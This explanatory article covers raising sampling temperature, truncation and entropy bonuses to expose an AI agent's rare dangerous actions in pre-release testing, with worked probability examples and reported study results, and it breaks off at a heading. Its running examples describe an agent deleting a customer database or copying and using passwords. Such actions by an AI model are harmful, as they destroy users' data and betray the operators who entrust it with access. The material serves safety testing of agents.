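# Raising sampling temperature and entropy bonuses to find an agent's rare dangerous actions

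## Why make an agent more random in order to test it?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command, and reading the result. In most current agents, a language model chooses the actions partly at random, so the same agent can act differently in the same situation. Before release, developers run an agent through trial tasks to look for dangerous behaviour. A trial of a few thousand decisions catches what the agent does often, but it will almost certainly miss an action that the agent takes once in a million decisions. An agent with many users may make a million decisions in a day.

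Testers can make an agent's choices more random so that unlikely actions come up sooner and a test of practical size may contain some. But a more random agent also makes mistakes that the ordinary agent does not, so a failure found this way may result from the added randomness and never occur in the product.

### How an agent makes a choice

Suppose a coding agent has to move a company's customer database to a new server. At some point it can either back up the old database or delete it. The agent's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One run through the task, from the first instruction to the last command, is called a rollout or trajectory.

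A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each next token, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A command that deletes a database takes several tokens, but suppose for simplicity that the agent's choice comes down to one token with two candidates, "back up" with a logit of 13.8 and "delete" with a logit of 0. Since e to the power of 13.8 is about a million and e to the power of 0 is 1, the agent deletes the database about once in a million such choices. Deletion is then a tail action, one that the policy takes with very low probability in ordinary use.

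The sampling software divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, before applying softmax. At T = 1 the logits stay the same. At T = 2 the logits in the example become 6.9 and 0, and the chance of deletion rises to about one in a thousand. Temperatures below 1 make the most likely token even more likely. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the limits. As the temperature grows without bound, the options become equally likely, and as it falls to zero, the probability of the top option approaches 1. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the options, so it can't make deletion more likely than the backup.

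Greedy decoding, the limit of temperature zero, always takes the most probable token, so a greedy agent in the example always makes the backup. Real systems vary slightly because computer arithmetic rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499, where a tiny numerical difference changes the choice and the text that follows. Rounding can break a near tie like this one, but it cannot make a one-in-a-million option the most probable, so a thousand repetitions at temperature zero reveal almost nothing about the deletion.

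Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is the sum of each option's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. With base-2 logarithms, an even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. The example agent has about 0.00002 bits at T = 1 and about 0.01 bits at T = 2, which is still very close to certainty. Mattei and Loureiro show that, for a single choice, entropy rises with temperature, and that the tempered distribution is the closest to the original, in an information-theoretic sense, of all distributions with the same entropy. Temperature is therefore a fairly gentle way to add randomness to one choice. But they dispute the common belief that a higher temperature also makes a language model's whole outputs more diverse, which matters here because a rollout is a very long output.

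### What a clean test can rule out

If an agent takes an action with probability p at each decision, and the decisions are independent, it takes 1/p decisions on average to see the action once. For the deletion, that is a million. But a tester who runs a million decisions still has a 37% chance of seeing no deletion, and needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The same reasoning shows how little a clean result proves. If an agent fails with probability p on each decision, the chance of n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test is the p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. After 1,000 decisions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

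| Decisions tested, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible (95%) | Harms a day at that rate, with a million decisions a day | Chance that a test of this size would show a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |

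Even the rate in the last row is not especially comforting. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures to illustrate scale. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one is about 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week. Supporting a rate this low takes three million clean decisions. If a rollout contains a hundred decisions and lasts an hour, that means 30,000 hours of running, and each new version of the model has to be tested from the start.

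Ordinary tests are much smaller than that. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. They note that a test can miss a failure just because it is too small, even when its queries are a perfect sample of what users will send.

Testing a model with one answer per request can miss most of the requests it will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight chat models (models whose networks anyone can download), without trying to trick them into complying. They took one greedy answer to each request, then 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0, and had an automatic judge mark each answer as harmful or harmless. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the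 requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The rate rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The greedy test also gave Llama and Qwen the same rate, although they differed by ten percentage points after 10,000 samples.

These numbers may be somewhat too high, because a judge that errs occasionally will wrongly flag something in 10,000 answers. But if the judge raises false alarms equally often on every model, the result for Olmo-3-7B implies that they account for at most 17.9% of the requests, far short of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment tested answers to questions, though, and the results may differ for an agent's actions. It also took more than three million answers per model, all at an unmodified temperature, and raising the temperature is supposed to avoid sampling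 on that scale.

An agent can have an overall failure rate of one in a million in two different ways. The example agent might run a one-in-a-million risk with every database it handles. Or it might be safe with nearly all of them but delete the database almost every time in one situation out of a million, such as when an old server has the word "test" in its name. Angell and colleagues draw this distinction between the range of inputs a model meets and the range of outputs it gives to any one input, and Jones and colleagues found that risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce the bad behaviour. Raising the temperature addresses the first case, where the dangerous action is an unlikely output in a familiar situation. In the second case, the tester has to find the server with "test" in its name, and the agent needs no extra randomness to fail there.

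### Searching for failures and training them away

People who test a finished agent raise the sampling temperature, without changing the network, to find rare actions in fewer decisions. In the example, 3,000 decisions at T = 2 have about a 95% chance of including the deletion, while the same chance at T = 1 would require three million.

Developers have a separate reason to add randomness during training. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, a reward signal scores its actions, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more probable. A developer can penalize deleting a database without permission, but the penalty acts only on deletions that occur. A training run with 100,000 such choices has about a 10% chance of containing even one deletion. In the other 90% of runs, the penalty never applies, and the deletion rate stays roughly the same unless training on other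 actions happens to change it. To make deletions more likely to occur during training, so that the penalty can apply, developers can raise the temperature of the training rollouts or add an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more actions.

A search succeeds if it finds failures that the deployed agent would also commit, at a rate high enough to matter. Training succeeds if the deployed agent deletes fewer databases afterwards, even if the training rollouts looked strange. Both are judged by how the agent behaves at its deployment temperature, the temperature used in real use, with any truncation (the removal of low-probability tokens before sampling) also applied.

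Testing at a raised temperature depends on whether the failures it produces resemble those that occur at the deployment temperature. They may not, because at T = 2 the software draws every token from a flattened distribution, including those in file names, numbers and the agent's notes to itself. Two rollouts could both end with the customer database deleted, but for different reasons. In one, the agent works coherently, concludes that the old copy is redundant and deletes it before checking the new one. This looks like a lapse of judgement that the deployed agent could well repeat. In the other, a stray token changes the name of a scratch database into the name of the real one, and the agent's routine clean-up command deletes it. The deployed agent might make that slip once in a trillion attempts, if ever, but a simple count of deletions treats the two failures alike.

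Raising the temperature can also hide dangerous behaviour, because some harms take competence. An agent that copies out passwords and later uses them must follow a plan through dozens of steps. A high temperature may make the agent too incoherent to finish the plan, and the test then misses the behaviour that mattered most.

### Deployment temperatures and access to the setting

Where providers publish a default temperature, it is usually 1. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, gives a range from 0 to 2 with a default of 1, and states that support for settings differs by model. For earlier Claude models on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, AWS's *Request and Response* gives a range from 0 to 1, also with a default of 1. A ceiling of 1 is an obstacle to this kind of testing, because although a tester can raise the temperature of an agent that normally runs at, say, 0.3,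 they cannot make the distribution flatter than the model's own.

The large providers mostly no longer let developers set the temperature of their newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they set "reasoning effort", which governs how much the model reasons before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so nobody outside the company can vary their temperature. Testers can vary the temperature of GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning switched off, so they can't test an agent that normally reasons before acting as it would actually run. The same rule applies to log-probabilities, which would otherwise show a tester how likely a rare token was without waiting for it to appear.

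Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature because some values return an error, a restriction that already applied to Claude Opus 5. AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5.1* says temperature "must be 1.0 or unset". According to *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, an account of Google's migration guide, those two models accept requests that include a temperature but ignore the value, and later generations will reject such requests.

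It is worse for a tester if a temperature setting is silently ignored than if it returns an error, because an error at least shows that the setting was rejected. An intermediary can also ignore the setting. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature as unsupported and ignored for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who requested T = 1.5 through OpenRouter would get ordinary behaviour and could easily conclude that the agent stays safe under added randomness. Before trusting such a result, it makes sense to send one open-ended prompt many times at both the ordinary and the raised temperature and check that the answers vary more at the higher one.

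If a model still accepts a temperature setting, the agent's developer normally chooses it, because the agent's software sends the temperature with each request and users of the finished product may never see it. For example, in the support thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, users of the coding tool Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer worked because Cursor's software was still sending a temperature, which the model had stopped accepting.

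Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines controls the sampling code and can set any temperature. Only the developers of the strongest closed models, and outside evaluators they give special access, can test those models at high temperature. Everyone else has to use open-weight models or closed models that still accept a temperature setting.

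## What does a higher temperature do to the odds of a rare action?

In the two-token example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the probability of the deletion from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Real vocabularies have around 100,000 tokens or more, and at most points in a text nearly all of them make no sense. Sampling one of these invalid tokens, such as a Finnish syllable halfway through a backup command, produces noise rather than a dangerous action. Each may be even less likely than the deletion, but there are many of them, and a higher temperature makes them more likely too. Whether it helps a tester depends largely on whether the probability of the deletion grows faster than the combined probability of the invalid tokens.

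### The odds rule

Write z for a token's logit and Z for the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the token's probability is p = e^z / Z. Dividing the logit by T turns e^z into e^(z/T), which equals (Z × p)^(1/T). The factor Z^(1/T) is the same for every token, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. What remains is:

tempered probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

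The formula uses only the probabilities, so a tester who can see them but not the logits can still calculate the tempered distribution exactly.

The normalizing sum cancels in the odds between two tokens a and b, which become (p(a) / p(b))^(1/T), where p is the probability at T = 1. At T = 3, odds of a million to one shrink to a hundred to one. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives real next-token probabilities that fit this rule. The prompt ends partway through a sentence saying that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of, and at T = 1 the model puts 98.3% on "light" and 1.3% on "sunlight", odds of about 76 to 1. At T = 3 the two tokens have 34.4% and 8.1%, odds of 4.2 to 1, which matches the cube root of 76.

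Temperature never changes the ranking of tokens at a given step, because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps them in order. The formula also doesn't depend on what a token means, so a dangerous token and a meaningless one with the same probability get the same boost.

The rule also covers agents that run below T = 1. Changing the temperature for a test raises the odds to the power of the deployment temperature divided by the test temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, puts the usual defaults between 0.6 and 1.0, with 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. If an agent running at 0.6 picks a token once in a million times, the odds against that token at T = 1 are 10^(6 × 0.6), or about 4,000 to one. Testing at T = 1 therefore makes the token about 250 times more frequent without making the distribution flatter than the one the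 model learned, so a provider's temperature limit of 1 is much less of an obstacle for an agent like this.

### A hundred thousand invalid tokens

Now suppose the leading token has a probability near 1, the dangerous token has a probability of one in a million (1e-6), and 100,000 invalid tokens each have a probability of one in a billion (1e-9). The formula gives the following.

| Temperature | Leading token | Dangerous token | All invalid tokens together | Chance of 500 tokens with no invalid one |
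|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 1e-6 | 0.01% | 95% |
| 1.2 | 99.7% | 1e-5 | 0.3% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 91% | 9e-5 | 9% | 2e-21 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.4e-4 | 76% | effectively zero |

Sampling at T = 2 takes the square root of each probability and then divides by the sum of those square roots. The leading token keeps a weight of about 1, and the dangerous token gets 0.001. Each invalid token gets only 0.00003, but 100,000 of them add up to 3.2. The total is 4.16, so the dangerous token's probability is 0.00024, about a quarter of what it was in the two-token example, because the invalid tokens now hold most of the probability.

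Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 makes the dangerous token about 90 times more likely and each invalid token about 900 times more likely. The invalid tokens gain more because they were less likely at T = 1.

Raising the temperature also increases the dangerous token's probability only up to a point. The derivatives in Mattei and Loureiro imply that a token's probability rises with temperature only while its logit is below the average logit, weighted by each token's probability at the current temperature. As the invalid tokens gain probability, that average falls. In the example, the dangerous token's probability peaks at about 2.5e-4 near T = 1.9. By T = 3 it is back to 1e-4, and at very high temperatures it approaches one in 100,002, the same as every other token's.

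The last column of the table gives the chance of writing L tokens without an invalid one, which is (1 − e)^L if invalid tokens have a combined probability e at each step. At T = 1.5, e is 0.09, so the chance of writing 500 tokens without an invalid one is 0.91^500, or about 3 × 10^-21. For an agent, 500 tokens is short, perhaps a paragraph of reasoning and a few commands.

A tester needs to combine the two columns, because a useful rollout must reach the choice between backup and deletion intact and then delete. Suppose the agent writes 500 tokens before that choice. At T = 1, the survival chance multiplied by the dangerous token's probability is about 1 in a million. The product peaks at roughly three times that near T = 1.14, then falls sharply. With only 50 tokens before the choice, the best temperature is about 1.3 and the gain is about thirteenfold. Neither case allows a thousandfold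 gain, which is one reason to consider raising the temperature for only some of the tokens.

### How real models compare with the example

Unlike in the example, steps differ from one another, and an agent can recover from a bad token. The number of tokens that fit at a given step ranges from one to hundreds. Models often write a stray word and carry on sensibly, and an agent that mistypes a command gets an error message and can try again. But a stray token can also confuse what follows and make further errors more likely.

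La Rosa measured the accuracy of thirteen open-weight models at different temperatures on school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and a harder multiple-choice test (MMLU-Pro). Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, without truncation, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. The answers were about 400 tokens long. In the 100,000-token example, fewer than 1% of answers that long would be free of invalid tokens at T = 1.3, which is clearly too pessimistic for the seven less affected models.

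In the fragile models, though, the damage looks much like what the example predicts. The share of outputs that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while wrong answers did not increase. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label a sample of outputs without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. Among the sampled Llama-3.1-8B outputs that hit the length limit, it labelled all those at T = 1.3 as degenerate text and all those at T = 0.7 as coherent but cut off.

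Answer length mattered too, as the survival formula implies. La Rosa raised the temperature further for three models, and all three collapsed by T = 2. Each collapsed at a lower temperature on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K, where the answers are about half as long. Some steps are more fragile than others, however. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), which La Rosa cites, traces high-temperature losses in mathematics to wrong tokens at a few critical positions.

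No single temperature is safe for every model. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B differ only in the training applied to their shared base model, yet Hermes lost half as much accuracy on MMLU-Pro. A tester would have to measure the breaking point for each agent. La Rosa's results suggest this can be done without grading answers, because the share of outputs that run to the length limit separates fragile models from robust ones. The models in the study had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters and answered with their reasoning mode off, so the results may not carry over to a large reasoning model that works on a task for hours. The survival formula gives some reason to expect a lower breaking point for these longer rollouts.

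### Heating each token and flattening whole rollouts

Sampling software applies temperature to one token at a time, without accounting for what follows. One could instead apply it to complete rollouts, by raising the probability of each one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of these powers over all rollouts. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the ordinary method "myopic" and show that the two procedures generally give different results.

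A rollout's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so flattening whole rollouts and heating tokens both start from that product raised to the power 1/T. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that they differ in what they divide by. Flattening whole rollouts divides them all by the same constant. Heating tokens divides at each step by the sum of that step's token probabilities, each raised to 1/T, and this sum depends on the path. Above T = 1, the sum is close to 1 where the model is nearly certain and larger where many tokens are plausible. A rollout with many open-ended steps therefore loses more under token heating than under whole-rollout flattening.

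Shih and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three sensible actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and the remaining 0.1 to irrelevant answers. Two of the actions begin with "tap", so that first token has a probability of 0.6, against 0.3 for "close". Lowering the temperature therefore favours the two tapping actions, and the probability of "close door" falls towards zero, even though all three actions were equally likely at first.

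Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. If the irrelevant answers all start with one other token, the first-token probabilities at T = 2 are 47% for "tap", 33% for "close" and 19% for the rest. The 47% for "tap" then splits evenly between two actions, which leaves "tap door" with 24% and "close door" with 33%. Applying the temperature to complete answers instead would have kept the three actions equal, at 28% each. Temperature cannot reorder the tokens at one step, but it can reorder whole actions, because actions take several tokens and some start with the same token. The number of deletions in a test at a raised temperature therefore depends partly on how the agent's commands divide into tokens.

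Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact size of the gap. For two candidate tokens a and b, the odds under whole-rollout scaling equal the odds under token-level scaling times

exp((1 − 1/T) × (H(a) − H(b)))

where H is the Rényi entropy (a generalisation of ordinary entropy, here of order 1/T) of everything that could follow the token. If N continuations are equally likely, H is simply ln N, and the factor becomes (N(a) / N(b))^(1 − 1/T). They state the result for temperatures below 1, but the algebra is the same above 1, with the direction reversed.

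Suppose "back up" has 10,000 equally likely continuations, because a careful backup involves many small choices, and "delete" has only 4. At T = 2, the factor is the square root of 4/10,000, or 0.02, so the odds of deleting rather than backing up would be 1/50 as high if the temperature were applied to whole rollouts instead of to each token.

Flattening the distribution over whole rollouts is not necessarily a better test, because it could well produce more gibberish. A stray token probably leaves the model less certain about what comes next, and above T = 1 the formula favours tokens that can be followed by many different continuations. The flattened distribution is also impossible to compute directly, since 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 make 10^2500 possible sequences. Approximations exist, but they are mostly used to sharpen the distribution instead. Karan and Du (2025), in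 *Reasoning with Sampling*, repeatedly regenerate parts of an answer and accept or reject the changes, in order to favour likely answers and improve a model's reasoning. Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, run several of these sampling chains in parallel, but even the most exploratory chain is no flatter than the model's own distribution.

The two procedures sometimes agree. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that they coincide on the final token, where no tokens remain to be generated. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that they match exactly when every candidate token has equally varied continuations, and approximately when the variation is small. They agree exactly in the 100,000-token example because it treats every step as alike, whatever came before. The gap is probably widest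 at an agent's early decisions, since one command can lead to hours of further work and another can end the task.

### Why more temperature can mean less variety

Mattei and Loureiro show that, among distributions with a given entropy, the tempered distribution is the closest to the original. Their result concerns a single choice. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over samples from the new distribution q, where p is the original.

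One of their examples has three options with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, which give an entropy of 0.52 bits. The smallest change that raises the entropy to 1.30 bits makes the probabilities about 62%, 26% and 12%. A temperature of about 2.7 produces exactly these probabilities.

The theorem is a fair reason to prefer temperature to cruder ways of adding randomness, such as occasionally replacing the agent's choice with a uniformly random one. But it treats all tokens alike. In the 100,000-token example at T = 1.5, temperature is the gentlest way to reach the choice's entropy of about 1.95 bits, but invalid tokens account for about 1.82 of those bits and the dangerous token for only 0.001.

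The guarantee does not hold for sequences, as Mattei and Loureiro show with a toy language model that writes two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with 51% probability. If it is 1, the second token is also 1 with 51% probability. If it is 0, the second token is also 0 with 99% probability.

At T = 0.1 the first token is 1 about 60% of the time, and the two-token output has a total entropy of 1.55 bits. Raising the temperature to 0.57 reduces the total to 1.52 bits, even though each choice becomes more random. The first token is now 1 only 52% of the time, so the model less often reaches the branch where the second token is a coin flip, and more often reaches the branch where it is almost fixed. This change lowers the total entropy by more than the extra randomness at each step raises it.

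An agent could behave the same way. Suppose its most likely first move is to inspect the servers, which leads to many different actions, and its second most likely is to stop and ask the user, which leads to one standard message. Raising the temperature on the first move makes the agent ask more often, so the tester sees fewer of the varied rollouts.

It is doubtful that this effect matters much in practice. In the toy model, entropy rises again above T = 0.57, reaching 1.55 bits at T = 1 and 1.72 at T = 2, so the effect does not appear at the temperatures a tester would use. It would appear there in a model whose probabilities at T = 1 match the toy model's at T = 0.1, but raising that model's temperature from 1 to 2 lowers its entropy only from 1.55 to 1.54 bits. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether real language models show the effect. With a full vocabulary, invalid tokens would probably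 outweigh it. Still, a tester who wants to know whether a higher temperature has widened the range of an agent's actions should count the different actions rather than infer the answer from the temperature setting.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

After truncation has removed the low-probability tokens, the software rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Three methods are common:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
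- Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens and keeps the smallest set at the top whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the leading token's.

In the rainbow example of Nguyen and colleagues, the six most likely words hold 99.9% of the probability at T = 1 but only 54% at T = 3. Top-p, applied after temperature scaling, still keeps much of the remaining 46%, while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight".

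The order of raising the temperature and truncating matters for top-p and min-p, because both depend on the probabilities, which temperature changes. It doesn't matter for top-k, which uses only the ranking. According to La Rosa, llama.cpp, a popular program for running open-weight models, truncates first by default. Nguyen and colleagues describe the opposite order for min-p in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The same settings can therefore produce different tests on different software. At T = 2, the 100,000-token example gives the following results.

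| Truncation at T = 2 | Dangerous token | All invalid tokens together | Chance of 500 tokens with no invalid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4e-4 | 76% | effectively zero |
| Top-k of 40 | 1e-3 | 0.12% | 55% |
| Top-p of 0.95, after heating | 2.5e-4 | 75% | effectively zero |
| Top-p of 0.95, before heating | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Min-p of 0.05, in either order | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Top-p is the most erratic. Before the temperature is raised, the leading token alone exceeds 95%, so top-p removes every other token. Afterward, the leading token has 24%, and top-p has to keep about 93,000 invalid tokens to reach 95%. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of probability-based truncation in general in *Min-k Sampling*. They report that with top-k, top-p and min-p, more than 90% of the output is noise once the temperature exceeds 2.

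Top-k does very well in the table, but only because the dangerous token happens to rank second. With k = 40, it would never sample a dangerous token ranked 41st. And where only one token makes sense, it still keeps 39 that don't.

Raising the temperature before applying min-p has the same effect as loosening the cut-off. A min-p of 0.05 at temperature T keeps the tokens whose original probability was at least 0.05^T times that of the most likely token, which is 5% at T = 1 and 0.25% at T = 2. In the example, the one-in-a-million dangerous token gets through only above T = 4.6 and the invalid tokens only above T = 6.9, so a tester could in principle use a temperature between the two. That range exists only because the example has no tokens in the thousandfold gap between the dangerous token's probability and those of the invalid ones, and a real distribution is unlikely to have such a clear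 gap.

Other methods set the cut-off on the logits, so the same tokens remain at every temperature. Top-nσ keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. Ding and colleagues' min-k cuts at the steepest drop in the ranked logits, giving more weight to drops near the top. Both would remove the dangerous token in the example, since the steepest drop comes directly below the leading token.

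Truncation keeps high-temperature text coherent up to a point. In La Rosa's fragile models, the best truncation method for each model and task brought accuracy at T = 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues tested the older model Mistral 7B on the arithmetic problems at T = 1.5. It solved none of them without truncation, 0.7% with top-p and 18% with min-p, but at T = 3 even min-p scored zero. La Rosa also cites a reanalysis that gave every method the same amount of tuning and found no clear advantage for min-p. All these methods restore coherence by deleting improbable tokens, which may include the one the tester is looking for.

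Truncation at deployment can also rule out a rare token entirely. According to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's account of bugs in its service in 2025, Claude then used top-p with a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999. At 0.999, top-p keeps a token only if its probability and those of all lower-ranked tokens add up to more than 0.1%. A one-in-a-million token can meet that condition only if at least a thousand tokens rank at or below it. In the 100,000-token example, the dangerous token and those below it total only 0.01%, so the deployed agent would never choose that token. A higher-temperature test without the same truncation could still report it as a failure.

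A tester can avoid such false alarms by applying the deployment truncation first, then raising the temperature only for the tokens that remain. The deployed agent could then have chosen each sampled token at that point, so the rollout is possible in deployment, however unlikely.

Even when truncation removes a token, the agent may still carry out the act another way. An agent that cannot begin a command with "DROP" may delete the files under the database, or write a clean-up script that does so. An act can also be rare without containing a single rare token. Suppose a deletion requires six wrong choices in a row, such as skipping a check and misreading a log, and at each step the wrong choice has a probability of 10% and the right one 90%. The chance of all six is one in a million. Each of these tokens passes a top-p of 0.95 or a min-p of 0.05, so truncation in deployment would not block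 the deletion. At T = 1.5, each wrong choice has a probability of about 19%, and all six together about 4.4e-5. With min-p at 0.05, a test at that temperature would produce the six-step deletion about once in 23,000 attempts, but would never produce the single-token deletion.

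## How does an entropy bonus differ from a higher temperature?

An entropy bonus changes the network because it acts during training, unlike a higher temperature. The two can produce exactly the same probabilities for a single isolated decision, but they can differ a good deal over a longer task, because an agent trained with a larger bonus may take a different route through the task and meet different dangers.

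### The objective and its solution

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the policy's entropy at every decision, multiplied by a weight a, and looks for the policy that maximizes

expected total of (reward + a × entropy of the choice)

The entropy here uses natural logarithms, so an even split between two actions has an entropy of 0.69. At a = 0 the objective is the ordinary one. As a increases, the best policy becomes more random and earns less reward.

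The solution is easy to derive for one decision between two actions with values Q1 and Q2. If the policy takes the first action with probability p, the objective is p × Q1 + (1 − p) × Q2, plus the entropy of the choice multiplied by the bonus weight a. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives Q1 − Q2 = a × ln(p / (1 − p)), so the odds of the first action are exp((Q1 − Q2) / a). Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, show that in tasks with many decisions, the best policy likewise gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/a), where Q is the action's long-run value (what it earns now plus what the policy can expect to earn afterwards).

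The odds therefore depend only on how much worse an action is than the best one, measured in units of a.

| How much less the action is worth than the best one | Odds at a = 0.1 | Odds at a = 0.2 | Odds at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 5e-5 | 0.007 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 4e-44 | 2e-22 | 5e-5 |

This is the softmax function, with Q in place of the logits and the entropy bonus weight, a, in place of the temperature. For a single decision, retraining with a doubled gives the same policy as sampling the old one at T = 2.

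### Mistakes the reward ignores and mistakes it punishes

Suppose a developer trains the database agent with a = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a working migration. If the reward ignores what happens to the old database, deleting it and backing it up have the same value, and the fully trained policy deletes it half the time. If the reward subtracts 1 point for a lost database, the odds of deletion fall to about 5 in 100,000. If it subtracts 10 points, they fall to e^-100, and no feasible number of rollouts would contain a deletion. The bonus therefore exposes mistakes that the reward ignores but makes heavily penalized ones too rare to find, which also limits how much training with a safety penalty can gain from the extra randomness.

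A higher temperature flattens the probabilities the network already has, including those that did not come from the reward. A language model may avoid deleting databases because of the human-written text it first learned from, even if its later reward does not penalize deletion. A higher temperature weakens that habit but still leaves the model more likely to back up a database than to delete it. Long training with an entropy bonus would remove the habit entirely. If the resulting agent deletes databases, that is good evidence that the reward fails to penalize deletion, but poor evidence of how an agent trained without the bonus would behave.

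The formula describes a policy at the end of training, but developers usually start from a capable language model and stop long before that point, so much of the original behaviour survives. In addition, Q includes future entropy as well as future reward. This gives the agent some incentive to avoid irreversible actions that end the task early, even when the reward doesn't penalise them. In the earlier example, a backup has 10,000 equally likely continuations and a deletion has only 4, so the backup leads to more entropy later. If every continuation earns the same reward, the odds of deletion against backup are 4 to 10,000 at any positive entropy weight.

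### Why heating a policy is not the same as retraining it

Because Q includes future entropy, changing the entropy bonus's weight changes Q itself. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast their objective with Boltzmann exploration, which randomizes each action according to its value but does not account for future entropy. Raising the temperature of a finished policy has the same limitation.

The difference can be large. In a small example, an agent first chooses whether to work on the live database or on a copy. On the live database, it then chooses between a backup, which gives a total reward of 1, and a deletion, which gives 0.31. On the copy, it has 100 options, each of which gives 0.7.

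With a = 0.05, the odds of deletion on the live database are exp(−0.69/0.05), or about one in a million. The copy's value is 0.7 plus a bonus of 0.05 × ln 100 = 0.23 for a free choice among 100 options, or 0.93 in total. The live database's value is 1, so the policy mostly chooses the live one. At a = 0.1, the bonus rises to 0.46 and the copy's value to 1.16, so the policy mostly chooses the copy.

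| Policy | Chooses the live database | Deletions per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a = 0.05, sampled at T = 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| The same policy, sampled at T = 2 | 67% | 670 |
| Retrained with a = 0.1, sampled at T = 1 | 17% | 170 |

Raising the temperature keeps the agent's original preference for working in the live database and makes it more likely to delete data there. Retraining it with an entropy bonus makes it just as likely to delete data when it works in the live database, but it usually works elsewhere. Testing the retrained agent instead of the original at a higher temperature would therefore reveal only a quarter as many deletions.

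Retraining with an entropy bonus acts like raising the temperature on whole rollouts, whereas sampling software raises it on each token. If the environment responds predictably, the best policy under the full objective gives each complete rollout a probability proportional to exp(total reward / a). Doubling a then takes the square root of every rollout's probability and rescales, which token-by-token temperature does not do.

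### Walking along a cliff

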